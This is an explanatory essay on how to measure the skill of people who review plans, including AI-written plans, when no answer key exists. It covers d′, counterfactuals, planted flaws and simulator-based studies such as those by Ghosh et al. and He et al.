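# How to score people who review plans when no one yet knows whether the plan would work

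## Why a reviewer of plans is hard to score

Plan review means judging a proposed sequence of actions before anyone carries it out. Grant committees, hospital boards and planning officers do it every week. To measure how well they do it, researchers need to compare their verdicts with an answer key that records which plans contained flaws. Such a key is easy to make for many kinds of work, but there usually isn't one for plans.

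Scoring a reviewer is easier when the work under review can be checked. A short piece of code that counts the days between two dates but ignores leap years will return one day between 28 February and 1 March 2024, when the correct answer is two. If a written answer says the Suez Canal opened in 1896, a reference book will show that the year was 1869. Anyone can repeat either check within minutes and get the same result, so a researcher can label both items "flawed" before the reviewer sees them. But suppose the reviewer is given a town clinic's plan to shorten its waiting times by staying open until nine on three evenings a week, moving two nurses from the morning shift to cover those evenings, and texting patients appointment reminders. The reviewer may suspect that the mornings will run short of nurses, but no test or reference book can show today whether that is true.

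An answer key matters because reviewers often cannot tell when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied programming partly because people can test objectively whether code is correct. They had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the on-screen checks. Participants found and repaired 28 of 71 such defects. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Without an answer key, those 34 cases would look like sound approvals.

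The same question has become pressing for AI because several proposed safeguards have people approve plans that AI systems write. In Eric Drexler's "open agency" model, some AI systems generate many alternative plans, others criticise and compare them, and separate agents carry out the chosen one. His follow-up essay, *Role Architectures*, adds that "choice is a human function". *MONA* (2025) proposes a training method that also depends on the overseer's foresight, since it rewards an AI system for steps that the overseer expects to be useful later.

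### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

An approval step does not show that the person approving can find problems. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, argues that evaluations of human oversight should measure detection and the quality of interventions, not just whether an approval button exists. Detection has standard measures, which are easiest to follow if we first pretend that plans have an answer key.

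Suppose 20 of 100 plans are flawed and 80 are sound. A reviewer flags 14 of the flawed plans and 16 of the sound ones. The hit rate, the share of flawed plans flagged, is 14/20, or 0.70. The false-alarm rate, the share of sound plans flagged, is 16/80, or 0.20. Neither number is much use alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. The percentage of correct verdicts is worse, because this reviewer is right about 78 plans (14 flawed plans flagged and 64 sound plans approved), while someone who approves every plan without reading it is right about 80.

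Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, deals with this by separating skill from suspicion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the idea through a "decision variable". Applied to plans, it is the reviewer's impression of how wrong each plan looks. Flawed plans look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold brings more hits and more false alarms together. To get more hits and fewer false alarms at once, the reviewer has to become better at telling the groups apart. The measure d′ (d-prime) expresses that ability as the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations:

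d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. For the reviewer above, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d′ is about 1.37. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell flawed plans from sound ones. If the theory's assumptions hold, a d′ of 1.37 means that a reviewer shown one flawed and one sound plan side by side would pick the flawed one about 83% of the time.

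A more suspicious colleague flags 17 of the 20 flawed plans and 30 of the 80 sound ones. This colleague finds more flaws but judges only 67 of the 100 plans correctly, and has a d′ of 1.36. The two reviewers are almost equally skilled but differ in how readily they object. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar effect in court, where a judge's instructions about reasonable doubt change jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. A timid reviewer therefore needs a different remedy from an unskilled one.

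The formula for d′ assumes that reviewers' impressions of flawed and sound plans follow normal curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov note that testing this assumption requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no verdicts. With small samples, d′ can also be infinite, as it is for a reviewer who catches two flaws out of two and raises no false alarm on two sound items. A common correction adds half a hit, half a false alarm, one flawed item and one sound item before computing the rates, which gives that reviewer a d′ of 1.93. Plans take a long time to read, so a study of plan reviewers will often have few items per person and will need either a correction like this or data pooled across reviewers.

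A more serious difficulty is that the answer key may be wrong. Every figure above depends on someone having sorted the plans into 20 flawed and 80 sound. Suppose that 8 of the reviewer's 16 "false alarms" were real flaws that the researcher had overlooked, and that the researcher overlooked no others. The reviewer then caught 22 of 28 flawed plans and wrongly flagged 8 of 72 sound ones. The reviewer's d′ rises from 1.37 to 2.01 without any change in the verdicts. The accuracy of a reviewer's score therefore depends on the accuracy of the sorting, and three separate things make plans hard to sort.

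### The consequences come late

The clinic will know within a month whether its evening appointments fill up, but it may take years to learn whether its patients are healthier. By then the researcher's grant has ended and the reviewer has moved on. The usual response is to use a proxy outcome, an early or easily measured result that stands in for the one that matters. Waiting times are one such proxy, but they could fall because the clinic sees people sooner or because older patients who preferred the mornings have stopped coming.

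Finding out whether a plan works takes a lot of labor even when the plan can be carried out quickly, whereas a test suite can check a function in seconds. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested 43 research ideas, each small enough for one person to complete within three months. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out the projects, who spent an average of 103 hours each, and another 58 expert reviewers to score the results.

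Delay also deprives reviewers of practice with feedback. In the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had fared before the second round began. Participants repaired 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Familiarity with the tasks may account for some of the rise, so the experiment does not isolate the value of feedback. But a reviewer of clinic plans who learns the result after three years cannot use it to improve the reviews done in the meantime.

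*Role Architectures* recommends carrying out plans in increments and keeping them open to revision, so that mistakes appear while the stakes are low. This shortens the wait to learn whether a plan works if its faults show up early. It helps little when the first steps go well and the problems come at the end, and someone still has to approve the first step before seeing any results.

### Nobody sees what would have happened otherwise

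Seeing how a plan turns out is not enough to score its reviewer. The result has to be compared with what would have happened without the plan, and no record of that counterfactual exists. Suppose the clinic adopts its plan and waiting times rise by 10% over the winter. The plan was still a success if a bad influenza season would have pushed them up by 25% under the old timetable.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". The effect of a plan on one particular clinic is a difference between two quantities:

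effect = result with the plan − result without the plan

Only one of the possible outcomes can ever be observed for the same clinic over the same period. Holland's example is a child in the fourth grade who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. A test at the end gives the child's score under the new programme, but the score the child would have had under the standard one can never be observed. Flicking a light switch shows both states, but Holland argues that this reveals the switch's effect only because people assume the room would otherwise have stayed as it was. If the light had been flickering on its own beforehand, flicking the switch would prove much less.

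Holland describes two ways around the problem. A scientist can assume that a thing behaves the same on repeated trials, as with well-understood laboratory equipment. A statistician can instead give some units the treatment, leave others without it, and compare the average outcomes. Randomised trials are based on this second method, which could show whether evening opening shortens waits on average across 200 clinics. It would not show whether the plan was a good one for a particular clinic, which is what the reviewer has to judge. The average effect could be zero even if the plan helped half the clinics and harmed the rest.

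A simulated world, unlike a real town, can be restored to an earlier state to test what would have happened under a different action. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop, where AI agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. When an agent fails at a task, a second AI model picks one step and proposes a different action there. The software restores the shop to its exact state before that step, substitutes the new action and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times, then does the same with the agent's original action as a control, because an agent given a second chance sometimes succeeds without help. The score is the difference between the two success rates. On 62 failed runs, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control. The method is close to Holland's repeated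 trials, and the software checks the assumption behind them by replaying the recorded actions before each intervention and confirming that every observation is identical.

Reviewers of real plans are usually hard to score because their objections often stop the plans. Outcomes then exist only for approved plans, a problem called selective labels, so when a reviewer wrongly rejects a good plan, there is no outcome to reveal the mistake.

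### People disagree about what counts as good

Even if everyone knew in advance exactly what the clinic's plan would do, compared with not adopting it, they could still disagree about whether it is flawed. Working people would wait nine days less for an appointment, but retired people, who came in the mornings, would wait four days more, and two nurses would lose their evenings at home. The judgment depends on how much each of those effects should count, and a working patient, a retired patient and a nurse may answer differently without any of them having a fact wrong. Bugs in code seldom raise this problem, because the specification has already fixed what the function is for.

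*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that an AI agent can succeed technically at a task and still distribute burdens unfairly or violate rights. A researcher who scores plan reviewers by whether plans succeed has therefore chosen whose success to count, often without saying so.

People can disagree even about tasks with an agreed goal. Benchmarks that ask an AI model to find the decisive mistake in a failed run have usually compared its answer with a label from a person or a model. Canale and Soulis object that such a label is itself a judgement, and that models lose marks for naming another step at which the run could equally well have been saved. Their replay method needs no labels, because a program in the simulated shop compares the final state of the accounts, to the cent, with one the designers specified in advance. The designers thus decided what counted as a good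 outcome when they wrote the task, whereas a town council usually has to argue about that while it is already considering the plan.

### Finding a flaw and predicting an outcome

Studies of plan review tend not to distinguish between two tasks a reviewer might be asked to do: finding flaws and predicting the outcome. A flaw is a feature that makes the plan worse than it should be, given what someone could have known beforehand. Leaving the morning shift two nurses short could be a flaw. The outcome is what happens when the plan is carried out, and it depends only partly on the plan. It also depends on the executor (the person or system that carries out the plan), since a capable clinic manager can rescue a poor timetable, and on luck, since a burst pipe can ruin a good one.

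Si and colleagues had to limit how much the researchers carrying out each idea could affect its score. They let the 43 researchers change experimental details, such as the choice of data, but not the proposed method, and they checked the requested changes by hand. Otherwise, a strong researcher could have raised a weak idea's score by repairing it.

Luck is harder to control, and it can greatly lower even a perfect reviewer's score. Suppose 50 of 100 plans are sound, each with an 80% chance of success, and 50 are flawed, each with a 50% chance. On average, 40 of the sound plans and 25 of the flawed ones succeed. A perfect reviewer approves all the sound plans and flags all the flawed ones. Scored against outcomes, this reviewer is right about the 40 approved plans that succeeded and the 25 flagged plans that failed, for a score of 65%. The other 35 verdicts were also correct, but they count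 as errors because 10 sound plans failed and 25 flawed ones succeeded.

The comparison with weaker reviewers is more troubling. The table gives average scores for the perfect reviewer, the reviewer from the earlier example (hit rate 0.70, false-alarm rate 0.20), and one who approves every plan without reading it.

| Reviewer | Verdicts that match the flaws | Verdicts that match the outcomes | d′ with outcomes as the key |
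|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every flaw, no false alarms | 100% | 65% | 0.86 |
| Hit rate 0.70, false-alarm rate 0.20 | 75% | 59% | 0.42 |
| Approves every plan | 50% | 65% | 0 |

If we score reviewers by the percentage of their verdicts that match outcomes, the perfect reviewer ties with the one who reads nothing, and the moderately skilled reviewer comes last. This happens because a flawed plan in this example succeeds exactly half the time, so flagging it is right no more often than approving it. Catching flaws therefore doesn't raise a reviewer's score, while false alarms on sound plans lower it. Using d′ ranks the reviewers correctly but shrinks the differences between them, with the moderately skilled reviewer's score falling from 1.37 to 0.42. Outcomes do carry information about skill, but it takes many plans to measure it. Over 100 plans, chance alone typically shifts the six-point gap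 between the first two rows by about five points.

In their simulated shop, Canale and Soulis could measure luck and discard the runs in which it played a large part. They replayed the agent's own action five times in each of 143 candidate runs. They kept a failure only if the agent succeeded in at most 20% of the replays, and a success only if it succeeded in at least 80%, which left 103 runs. A plan that people carry out once gives only one result, so luck can't be measured this way.

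A reviewer who knows the result is also doing a different job from one who does not. Canale and Soulis gave AI models the full records of failed runs and told them the runs had failed. They also had the models watch the same runs live, without knowing the outcome and with one chance to step in. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but the weakest of the five models tested at preventing them, with a gap of 14.5 points on the same runs. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) examined a related weakness in people, who rate a decision as worse when it turned out badly, even if the information available at the time was the same.

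### Substitute keys

Researchers and institutions have put the following in place of the missing key:

- Planted flaws: in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), researchers left out a necessary step or added needless ones.
- Simulators: He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had an AI agent carry out everyday plans in a simulated environment.
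- Real execution: researchers carry out a proposed project, and experts score the result.
- Completion ratings: evaluators rate a development project after it has ended.
- Business results: researchers look at how firms in Nigeria fared after their founders submitted business plans.
- Expert panels: a group of doctors decides what counts as the right judgement.
- Hindsight: judges assess a decision after learning how it turned out.
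- Agreement between forecasters: researchers compare each person's forecast with the forecasts of others.

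## Flaws planted in plans for writing tasks

A researcher who plants a flaw in a plan knows it is there, so nobody has to carry out the plan and wait for the results to score its reviewers. Ghosh, Sarkar, Lindley and Poelitz used this method in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they accept a machine's output, such as a question they must answer before they can continue. The experiment compared how well several such questions helped people find flaws in AI-written plans.

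### The tasks and the flaws

The researchers recruited 214 people online in the UK and the US and gave them all the same five writing tasks. For each task, participants read a source document and pressed a button to see a plan, followed by a draft based on it. So that everyone saw the same text, the researchers had generated the plans and drafts in advance with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. To plant a flaw, they told the model which type of error to include and then inspected the output by hand.

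| Task | Steps in the plan | Planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Notice about improvements at a library | 4 | None |
| Report on user reviews of a productivity app | 6 | Incorrect step: stress the positives, although many reviews are complaints |
| Persuasive essay in favour of importing prescription drugs | 6 | None |
| Summary of a city council meeting for the mayor | 6 | Missing step: nothing about action items, which the task asked for |
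| Brief for a museum on new research into Anne Frank's death | 6 | Irrelevant steps: sort the article into themes and dwell on the diary's symbolic importance |

Participants then went through one of four review conditions. In the control group, 60 people clicked "Proceed". The 45 people in the "Assumptions" group chose at least one step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed in writing it, by picking from a list or in their own words. The 50 people in the "WhatIf" group named the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed. The remaining 59 answered both sets of questions. Before and after this stage, everyone rated how ready the plan and draft were for use, and they finished by writing feedback.

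### From written comments to scores

The detection scores come from that written feedback. Participants who had no objection could write "No feedback". The researchers compared each comment with their list of planted flaws and scored it 1 if it recognised the planted flaw, or if the plan had no planted flaw and the participant did not claim one. Anything else scored 0. The paper's accuracy figure is the average of these scores.

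They also counted the two kinds of mistake separately. Overreliance is the share of flawed outputs that participants accepted, or one minus the hit rate. Underreliance is the share of clean outputs that participants rejected, or the false-alarm rate. With both figures, a reader could calculate d′ for each group.

Scoring free text takes some judgment. Someone who suggests a warmer opening for the library notice may be objecting to the plan, or may be polishing a plan they think is fine. The researchers also offered a bonus for high-quality feedback, which gave people a reason to suggest something even when they saw nothing wrong. Two of the researchers independently coded a sample of another set of written answers, about critical thinking, and reported how well they agreed, but they report no such check for the detection scores.

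### What the comparison found

The Assumptions group had the highest accuracy, followed by the group with both prompts, the control group and the WhatIf group. Only the difference between the Assumptions and WhatIf groups was statistically significant (χ² = 7.20, p = 0.04 after correction for multiple comparisons). The Assumptions group also had the lowest overreliance and the WhatIf group the highest, and again only that difference was significant (χ² = 10.25, p = 0.008). Underreliance was highest in the control group and lowest in the Assumptions group, but none of the differences was significant. Participants generally did worse on the flawed plans than on the clean ones.

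Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the Assumptions prompt reduced overreliance most effectively. Their tests support only the narrower claim that people asked about assumptions missed fewer planted flaws than people asked what-if questions. The experiment did not establish that either prompt is better than no prompt. The Assumptions group changed their readiness ratings more often than the control group, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for individual differences, and changing a rating is not the same as finding a flaw. Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, although the detection scores of the group given both did not differ significantly from those of any other group.

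The p-values are probably too small as well. The reported effect size for overreliance (a Cramér's V of 0.19) fits a sample of 285 judgments, three from each of the 95 people in the two groups. The test therefore counted each person's three answers as independent, but a careful person is likely to be careful all three times. The same figures imply that overreliance differed between the groups by roughly 15 to 20 percentage points, if the average rate was between 20% and 80%.

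### An odds ratio that points the wrong way

Because each participant answered more than once, the researchers also fitted a mixed-effects model, which gives each participant a separate baseline and adjusts for the task and for survey answers about thinking style and experience with AI. In this model, the odds of an accurate answer in the Assumptions group were 0.45 times those in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75). The adjusted accuracy rates were 33% for Assumptions, 42% for both prompts, 52% for the control group and 58% for WhatIf. This ranking is the exact reverse of the raw one, although the paper describes the two as consistent.

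Most likely, the model predicted wrong answers and its output was mislabelled "accuracy". That would reverse the order of the groups. It would also explain why people appear more accurate on the flawed plans in the model but less accurate in the raw scores. The appendix also treats high numbers as bad, saying that the Assumptions prompt reduced the likelihood of *incorrect* judgments. The model may instead have counted every report of an error, right or wrong. This would explain the higher numbers on flawed plans, but not why the Assumptions group came last, because that group missed the fewest planted flaws.

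If the coding is reversed, the adjusted accuracy rates become 67% for Assumptions, 58% for the two prompts combined, 48% for the control group and 42% for WhatIf, and the odds ratio of 0.45 becomes about 2.2 in favour of the Assumptions prompt. The paper also reports that people who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking were less accurate, but under the corrected coding they would be more accurate.

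Some inconsistencies remain even after the labels are flipped. The appendix gives p = 0.002 for the difference between the Assumptions and control groups, but p = 0.33 after correction for multiple comparisons. Four groups allow only six comparisons, so the correction should raise 0.002 to about 0.01 at most. The 25-point gap between Assumptions and WhatIf is also about twice the largest gap consistent with the raw test, although adjusting for task and person could explain part of that. Until someone rechecks the data, the raw ranking is the safer result, and the model should not count as evidence that the Assumptions prompt beats no prompt.

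Even the raw ranking has two weaknesses. The first is that uneven dropout may have skewed it. The researchers assigned people to the four conditions in rotation, so the groups must have started almost equal in size. The researchers attribute the unequal final numbers to people dropping out. About 15 more people must have left the Assumptions group than the control group. If the less careful ones left, the group's average would have risen even if the prompt had no effect.

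The other weakness is that the Assumptions prompt revealed parts of the answer key. Its multiple-choice options were tied to particular steps of the plan, including the flawed ones. In the council task, where the planted flaw was the absence of action items, one option for the last step reads "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness". In the app-review task, an option for the flawed step mentions a balanced view of positives and negatives, which the plan lacked. Participants had to open only one step, which did not have to be a flawed one, but on average they opened more. Those who opened a flawed step got a hint that nobody in the control or WhatIf groups received.

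### What a planted key leaves out

An answer key of planted flaws contains only the flaws its writers thought of, so it can penalise a good reviewer. In this experiment, the council draft for the mayor states that the motion passed unanimously, but the transcript records only that it carried, with no vote count. A participant who caught this unsupported claim but overlooked the planted flaw, which was the missing action items, would have scored 0.

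The same thing can happen with a "clean" plan. According to the source document for the drug-importation essay, Canada fears shortages if Americans import much more of its medicine. The plan has a step for answering safety concerns but not this one, and the draft never mentions it. That is arguably a serious gap in an essay meant for a policy debate at a health ministry. But the key lists the plan as free of flaws, so a reviewer who rejected it for this gap would count as underreliant.

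Planted flaws also tend to be visible in the text. A reviewer can find the missing action items by comparing the plan with the instructions, without knowing anything about the city, Long Beach. By contrast, the clinic plan from the previous section doesn't mention that older patients prefer the mornings, so a reviewer could foresee the trouble only by knowing the patients. Someone could plant a flaw of that kind, but they would first have to know that it was a flaw, which brings back the original problem of not knowing whether a plan would work.

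Participants in this experiment also had the advantage of seeing the draft as well as the plan. Every flaw in a plan carried over into its draft, so people could notice that the finished report was too cheerful without looking at the step that caused it. In separate interviews, the researchers watched 12 people work through some of the same tasks. Five concentrated on the draft first, four began with the plan, and three used the plan mainly for reference. The scores therefore measure how well people review a plan together with its result, which is easier than judging a plan that nobody has carried out.

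Each type of flaw appeared in only one task. If people overlooked the missing step more often than the incorrect one, the cause might be that omissions are hard to notice or that people found the council minutes task dull. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this and make no claims about which types are harder to detect. This design also means that the hit rate and the false-alarm rate come from different tasks.

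Researchers can separate the effects of errors from those of task difficulty by varying the two independently. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 people who could use an AI system to make diagrams. They set the error rate at 10%, 30% or 50%, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used the system less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The study measured use of the system rather than detection of flaws, but the same design would work for plans. A researcher could write four versions of each plan (sound, with an incorrect step, with a missing step, with irrelevant steps) and show each reviewer one version of each plan, so that every flawed version could be compared with a sound one.

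### Planted errors in journal manuscripts

Medical editors tested reviewers with planted errors long before AI systems wrote plans. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers at the *British Medical Journal* three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method added. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

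A good review can have a low error count. Richard Smith, a former editor of the journal, described another test in which none of 300 reviewers spotted more than five of eight planted errors. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, had been one of them and replied in a letter in Times Higher Education's *Peer review not yet sunk* (2015). Greenhalgh had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered a fuller list on request. The editors never asked for one. On an error count, that review scores three out of eight at best, although it reached the right verdict and gave sufficient reasons. A researcher who scores reviewers of plans on the number of flaws they find, instead of on their verdicts, would similarly underrate a reviewer who stops at the first fatal flaw.

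### Estimating the flaws that nobody planted

Planted flaws can also help researchers estimate how many other flaws there are. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with proposing this for computer programs. Biologists count fish in a similar way. They release marked fish into a lake, catch a sample, and estimate the population from the share of the sample that is marked.

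Suppose a researcher plants 10 flaws in a set of plans. Reviewers find 6 of them, along with 9 flaws that nobody planted. They have found 60% of the planted flaws, and if they found the same share of the others, those 9 are 60% of the total:

estimated unplanted flaws = 9 × 10/6 = 15

About six real flaws would then still be undiscovered. The Air Force report also gets a total of 15 real flaws, but it first estimates all the flaws together, as 15 × 10/6 = 25, and then subtracts the 10 that were planted.

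The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. It would have been 18 if the reviewers had found five planted flaws, and about 13 if they had found seven. Reviewers with a 60% chance of catching each planted flaw will catch between four and eight of the ten about 90% of the time. Over that range, the estimate varies from about 11 to 23, even if the nine unplanted finds stay the same.

The calculation also assumes that planted and unplanted flaws are equally easy to find. According to the Air Force report, this may not hold even for software, where some bugs are found quickly and others are hard to find, and the hard-to-find ones lead to underestimates. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted flaws but only 30% of the real ones, the nine real flaws they found come from a total of 30, but the formula still estimates 15. Even errors planted by the same researchers can differ in how easy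 they are to spot. In all three papers that Schroter and colleagues sent out, reviewers detected biased randomisation more often than any other error.

The report's remedy is to sort errors by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each category. For plans, the categories might be flaws visible in the text and flaws that appear only when the plan is carried out. But if researchers can plant only visible flaws, they can't calculate a detection rate for the others.

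With plans, someone also has to confirm that the nine unplanted finds are real flaws, and there is usually no test for that. If only five of the nine are real, the estimate falls from 15 to about 8.

A related method needs no planted flaws. Two reviewers work separately, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed. If each finds eight flaws in the clinic's plan and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 8/6, or about 11. Together they have found ten, so about one should remain. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) studied estimates of this kind for software inspections and noted that few studies had compared them with the actual number of defects left. The clinic's estimate could be badly wrong if neither reviewer knows that older patients come in the mornings, because both would miss every flaw that follows from that fact and the overlap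 would not show this.

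## Everyday plans run in a simulator

Planted flaws test whether reviewers can find faults that a researcher thought of, while a simulator can expose faults that nobody listed. Software stands in for the bank or airline, an AI agent carries out the plan, and the researcher can see within minutes whether the agent completed the task. For their experiment with AI assistants, He and colleagues built such a simulator and also rated each plan by hand. Their data let researchers score the same reviewers against either the simulator results or the hand ratings.

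### Six errands and an AI agent

The researchers recruited 248 participants online and used six tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. For each task, an AI agent wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as a call to the simulated bank's payment service. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model that newer models had overtaken by the time the paper appeared in 2025. Its success rates are therefore out of date, but the scoring problems they reveal do not depend on the model's age.

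He and colleagues varied how much people could intervene. About half the participants could edit the plan before the agent carried it out, and the rest had to accept it. Within each half, some let the agent run automatically and others approved or corrected every action, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people. Participants earned an extra five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

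The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. A plan rated 1 left out part of the task. A 2 covered the task but broke the format the agent needed, a 3 contained a step that did not match the action the researchers expected, a 4 had missing or wrong details, and a 5 covered everything. They judged the results separately, by comparing the agent's actions with a reference sequence of actions they considered correct. A strict score required an exact match, while a more lenient score allowed harmless extra actions, such as an additional flight search. The success rates below use the lenient score.

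### Reviewers who could not tell the plans apart

Participants said whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome. Their answers can be scored as plan reviews by counting each "no" as a flag. The fully automatic group is the best to score because all 63 members judged the same six plans and nobody could change them. He et al. do not report a hit rate or d′, but both can be calculated from the trust averages in their Table 3.

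These participants distrusted the three imperfect plans 11%, 21% and 10% of the time, for a hit rate of 14%. They distrusted the three correct plans 6%, 13% and 19% of the time, for a false-alarm rate of about 13%.

d′ = z(0.14) − z(0.127) = −1.08 − (−1.14) = 0.06

The margin of error is at least ±0.3, so this result is compatible with a little skill or none. Another 64 participants also saw the unedited plans but could later correct the agent's actions. They distrusted 11% of the imperfect plans and 13% of the correct ones, for a d′ of −0.07.

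The design should have made the reviewers look better than they were. All three imperfect plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, and all three correct plans were for safer ones. Someone who dislikes letting software handle money would have flagged more imperfect plans than correct ones without finding any faults. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't record the reviewer's reason. In the currency task, the user gives the agent a bank password in plain text. A participant who objected to that would count as having caught the plan's flaw, although the flaw in the researchers' key concerned formatting. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of writing plans by requiring a comment that identified the flaw.

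The reviewers have some excuse, though, because two of the plans had features that were flaws only for this particular agent. The currency plan put buying euros and selling dollars under one main step. Since the agent could perform only one action per step, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A bank clerk with the same plan would have done both. The last step of the repair plan was to notify the customer, but the agent had no tool for that and booked the repair a second time. The tutorial explained the format, so the reviewers could have known about the one-action rule, but they had to judge the plan by how the software would carry it out, not by how a person would.

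### Two keys for the same plans

The researchers' ratings and the simulated results often disagree. The table covers the fully automatic group. Its last two columns give the share of participants whose verdict on the plan was right, scored first against the ratings and then against the simulated results.

| Task | Plan rating | Participants who trusted the plan | Successful runs | Right by the ratings | Right by the results |
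|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 0% | 11% | 11% |
| Card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% | 21% | 66% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% | 10% | 45% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Flights | 5 | 87% | 98% | 87% | 86% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 81% | 23% |

The last column is a calculation, not a figure from the paper. A verdict is right if the participant trusted the plan and the run succeeded, or distrusted it and the run failed:

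accuracy = trust × success + (1 − trust) × (1 − success)

For the card payment, this is 0.79 × 0.78 + 0.21 × 0.22, or about 0.66. For the trip, it is 0.81 × 0.06 + 0.19 × 0.94, or about 0.23. The formula assumes that people who trusted a plan were no more likely than others to get a successful run of it. This assumption is reasonable here because everyone in the group had the same plan and nobody could influence the agent.

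Changing the key makes most of the people who approved the card plan score as good reviewers instead of careless ones, and does the reverse to those who approved the trip. These gains and losses nearly cancel out, so the group's average accuracy only rises from 51% to 53%. Its d′ is 0.06 with ratings as the key and 0.08 with results. With either key, the conclusion is that this group could not tell good plans from bad ones. But a reviewer who flagged only the trip would score very differently under the two keys.

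It isn't clear which answer key is fairer. The ratings describe the plan itself, which is what a reviewer sees. But He and colleagues asked participants about the outcome, so a participant who expected the agent to carry out a good trip plan badly answered correctly when it did.

The card plan also shows that a successful run can be hard to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, the agent could not complete this task correctly because the plan had no step for looking up the full card number. Yet 78% of the runs counted as successes, and the strict score was the same. Perhaps the agent was capable enough that it often added the missing step on its own. Or the reference sequence may not have required the step, in which case either the rating was too harsh or the reference was too lax. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

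### When the executor spoils a good plan

The trip to Japan failed because of the agent. The plan told it to show the user several itineraries and ask which one they wanted. In the automatic condition there was no one to ask, and the agent usually chose a route that did not match the request, then booked hotels for it. If results were used as the answer key, every participant who approved this sound plan and got a failed run would be marked as having missed a flaw.

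Across all four groups, 235 of the 717 plans with the top rating ended in a wrong result. In 49% of those failures the agent filled in a wrong detail, and in another 49% it failed to produce a valid action. If scored by outcome, a reviewer who correctly approved all 717 plans would be marked wrong on about a third of them.

Some failures were easier to see once the plan had run. The fully automatic group also said whether they trusted the finished execution, and their judgments were right 66% of the time, compared with 51% for their judgments of the plans. In the currency task, 48% judged the result correctly, although only 11% had distrusted the plan. In the trip task, only 37% judged the result correctly. Even participants who could correct the agent's choice of itinerary ended up with the right trip less than a quarter of the time.

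A simulator can also score reviewers by the changes they make, since it can run both the original plan and the edited one. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their edits improved the currency plan slightly, and its success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But they lowered the average rating of all three correct plans. When the agent ran automatically, edited alarm plans succeeded 75% of the time and unedited ones 95%. Over all six tasks, automatic runs succeeded 47% of the time with editing and 54% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The edits therefore gave little evidence of a skill that the trust question had missed.

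### What the simulator and the reference leave out

A simulated bank or airline contains only what its builders put into it. In the flight task, for example, the user mentions an important meeting next Wednesday, then asks for a flight to Amsterdam tomorrow morning and a return flight tomorrow night. Unless tomorrow is that Wednesday, the traveller may well be back in London before the meeting. A human assistant would probably ask about the dates. The simulator issued the tickets, the plan received a 5, and 98% of the runs succeeded. A reviewer who distrusted the plan because of the odd dates would almost always count as wrong by either key.

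The card plan has a similar gap. It checks the debt and then pays $12,000 without confirming that the two amounts match. That omission never causes trouble in a simulation where the amounts always agree. He and colleagues acknowledge that real environments have dependencies and complexities that could change their findings. Because of this bias, the better a reviewer is at imagining what could go wrong outside the simulation, the more false alarms they will seem to raise.

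Scoring against a reference sequence can also fail good results. When participants had to accept the television repair plan but could correct the agent's actions, 42% of runs succeeded by the lenient score and 12% by the strict one. Most of the successful runs therefore reached an acceptable result without following the reference exactly.

Benchmarks for AI planning have the same problem. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) inspected a widely used set of scheduling problems and found that some had several valid meeting times but only one labelled answer. The answer key for the set's trip-planning problems counted a travel day as time spent in both cities, while the AI models counted it only in the city of departure and lost marks. Using an AI judge to compare plans with the reference adds another source of error. When the researchers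 had one model grade the same results three times, the success rate for one task varied by 12 percentage points.

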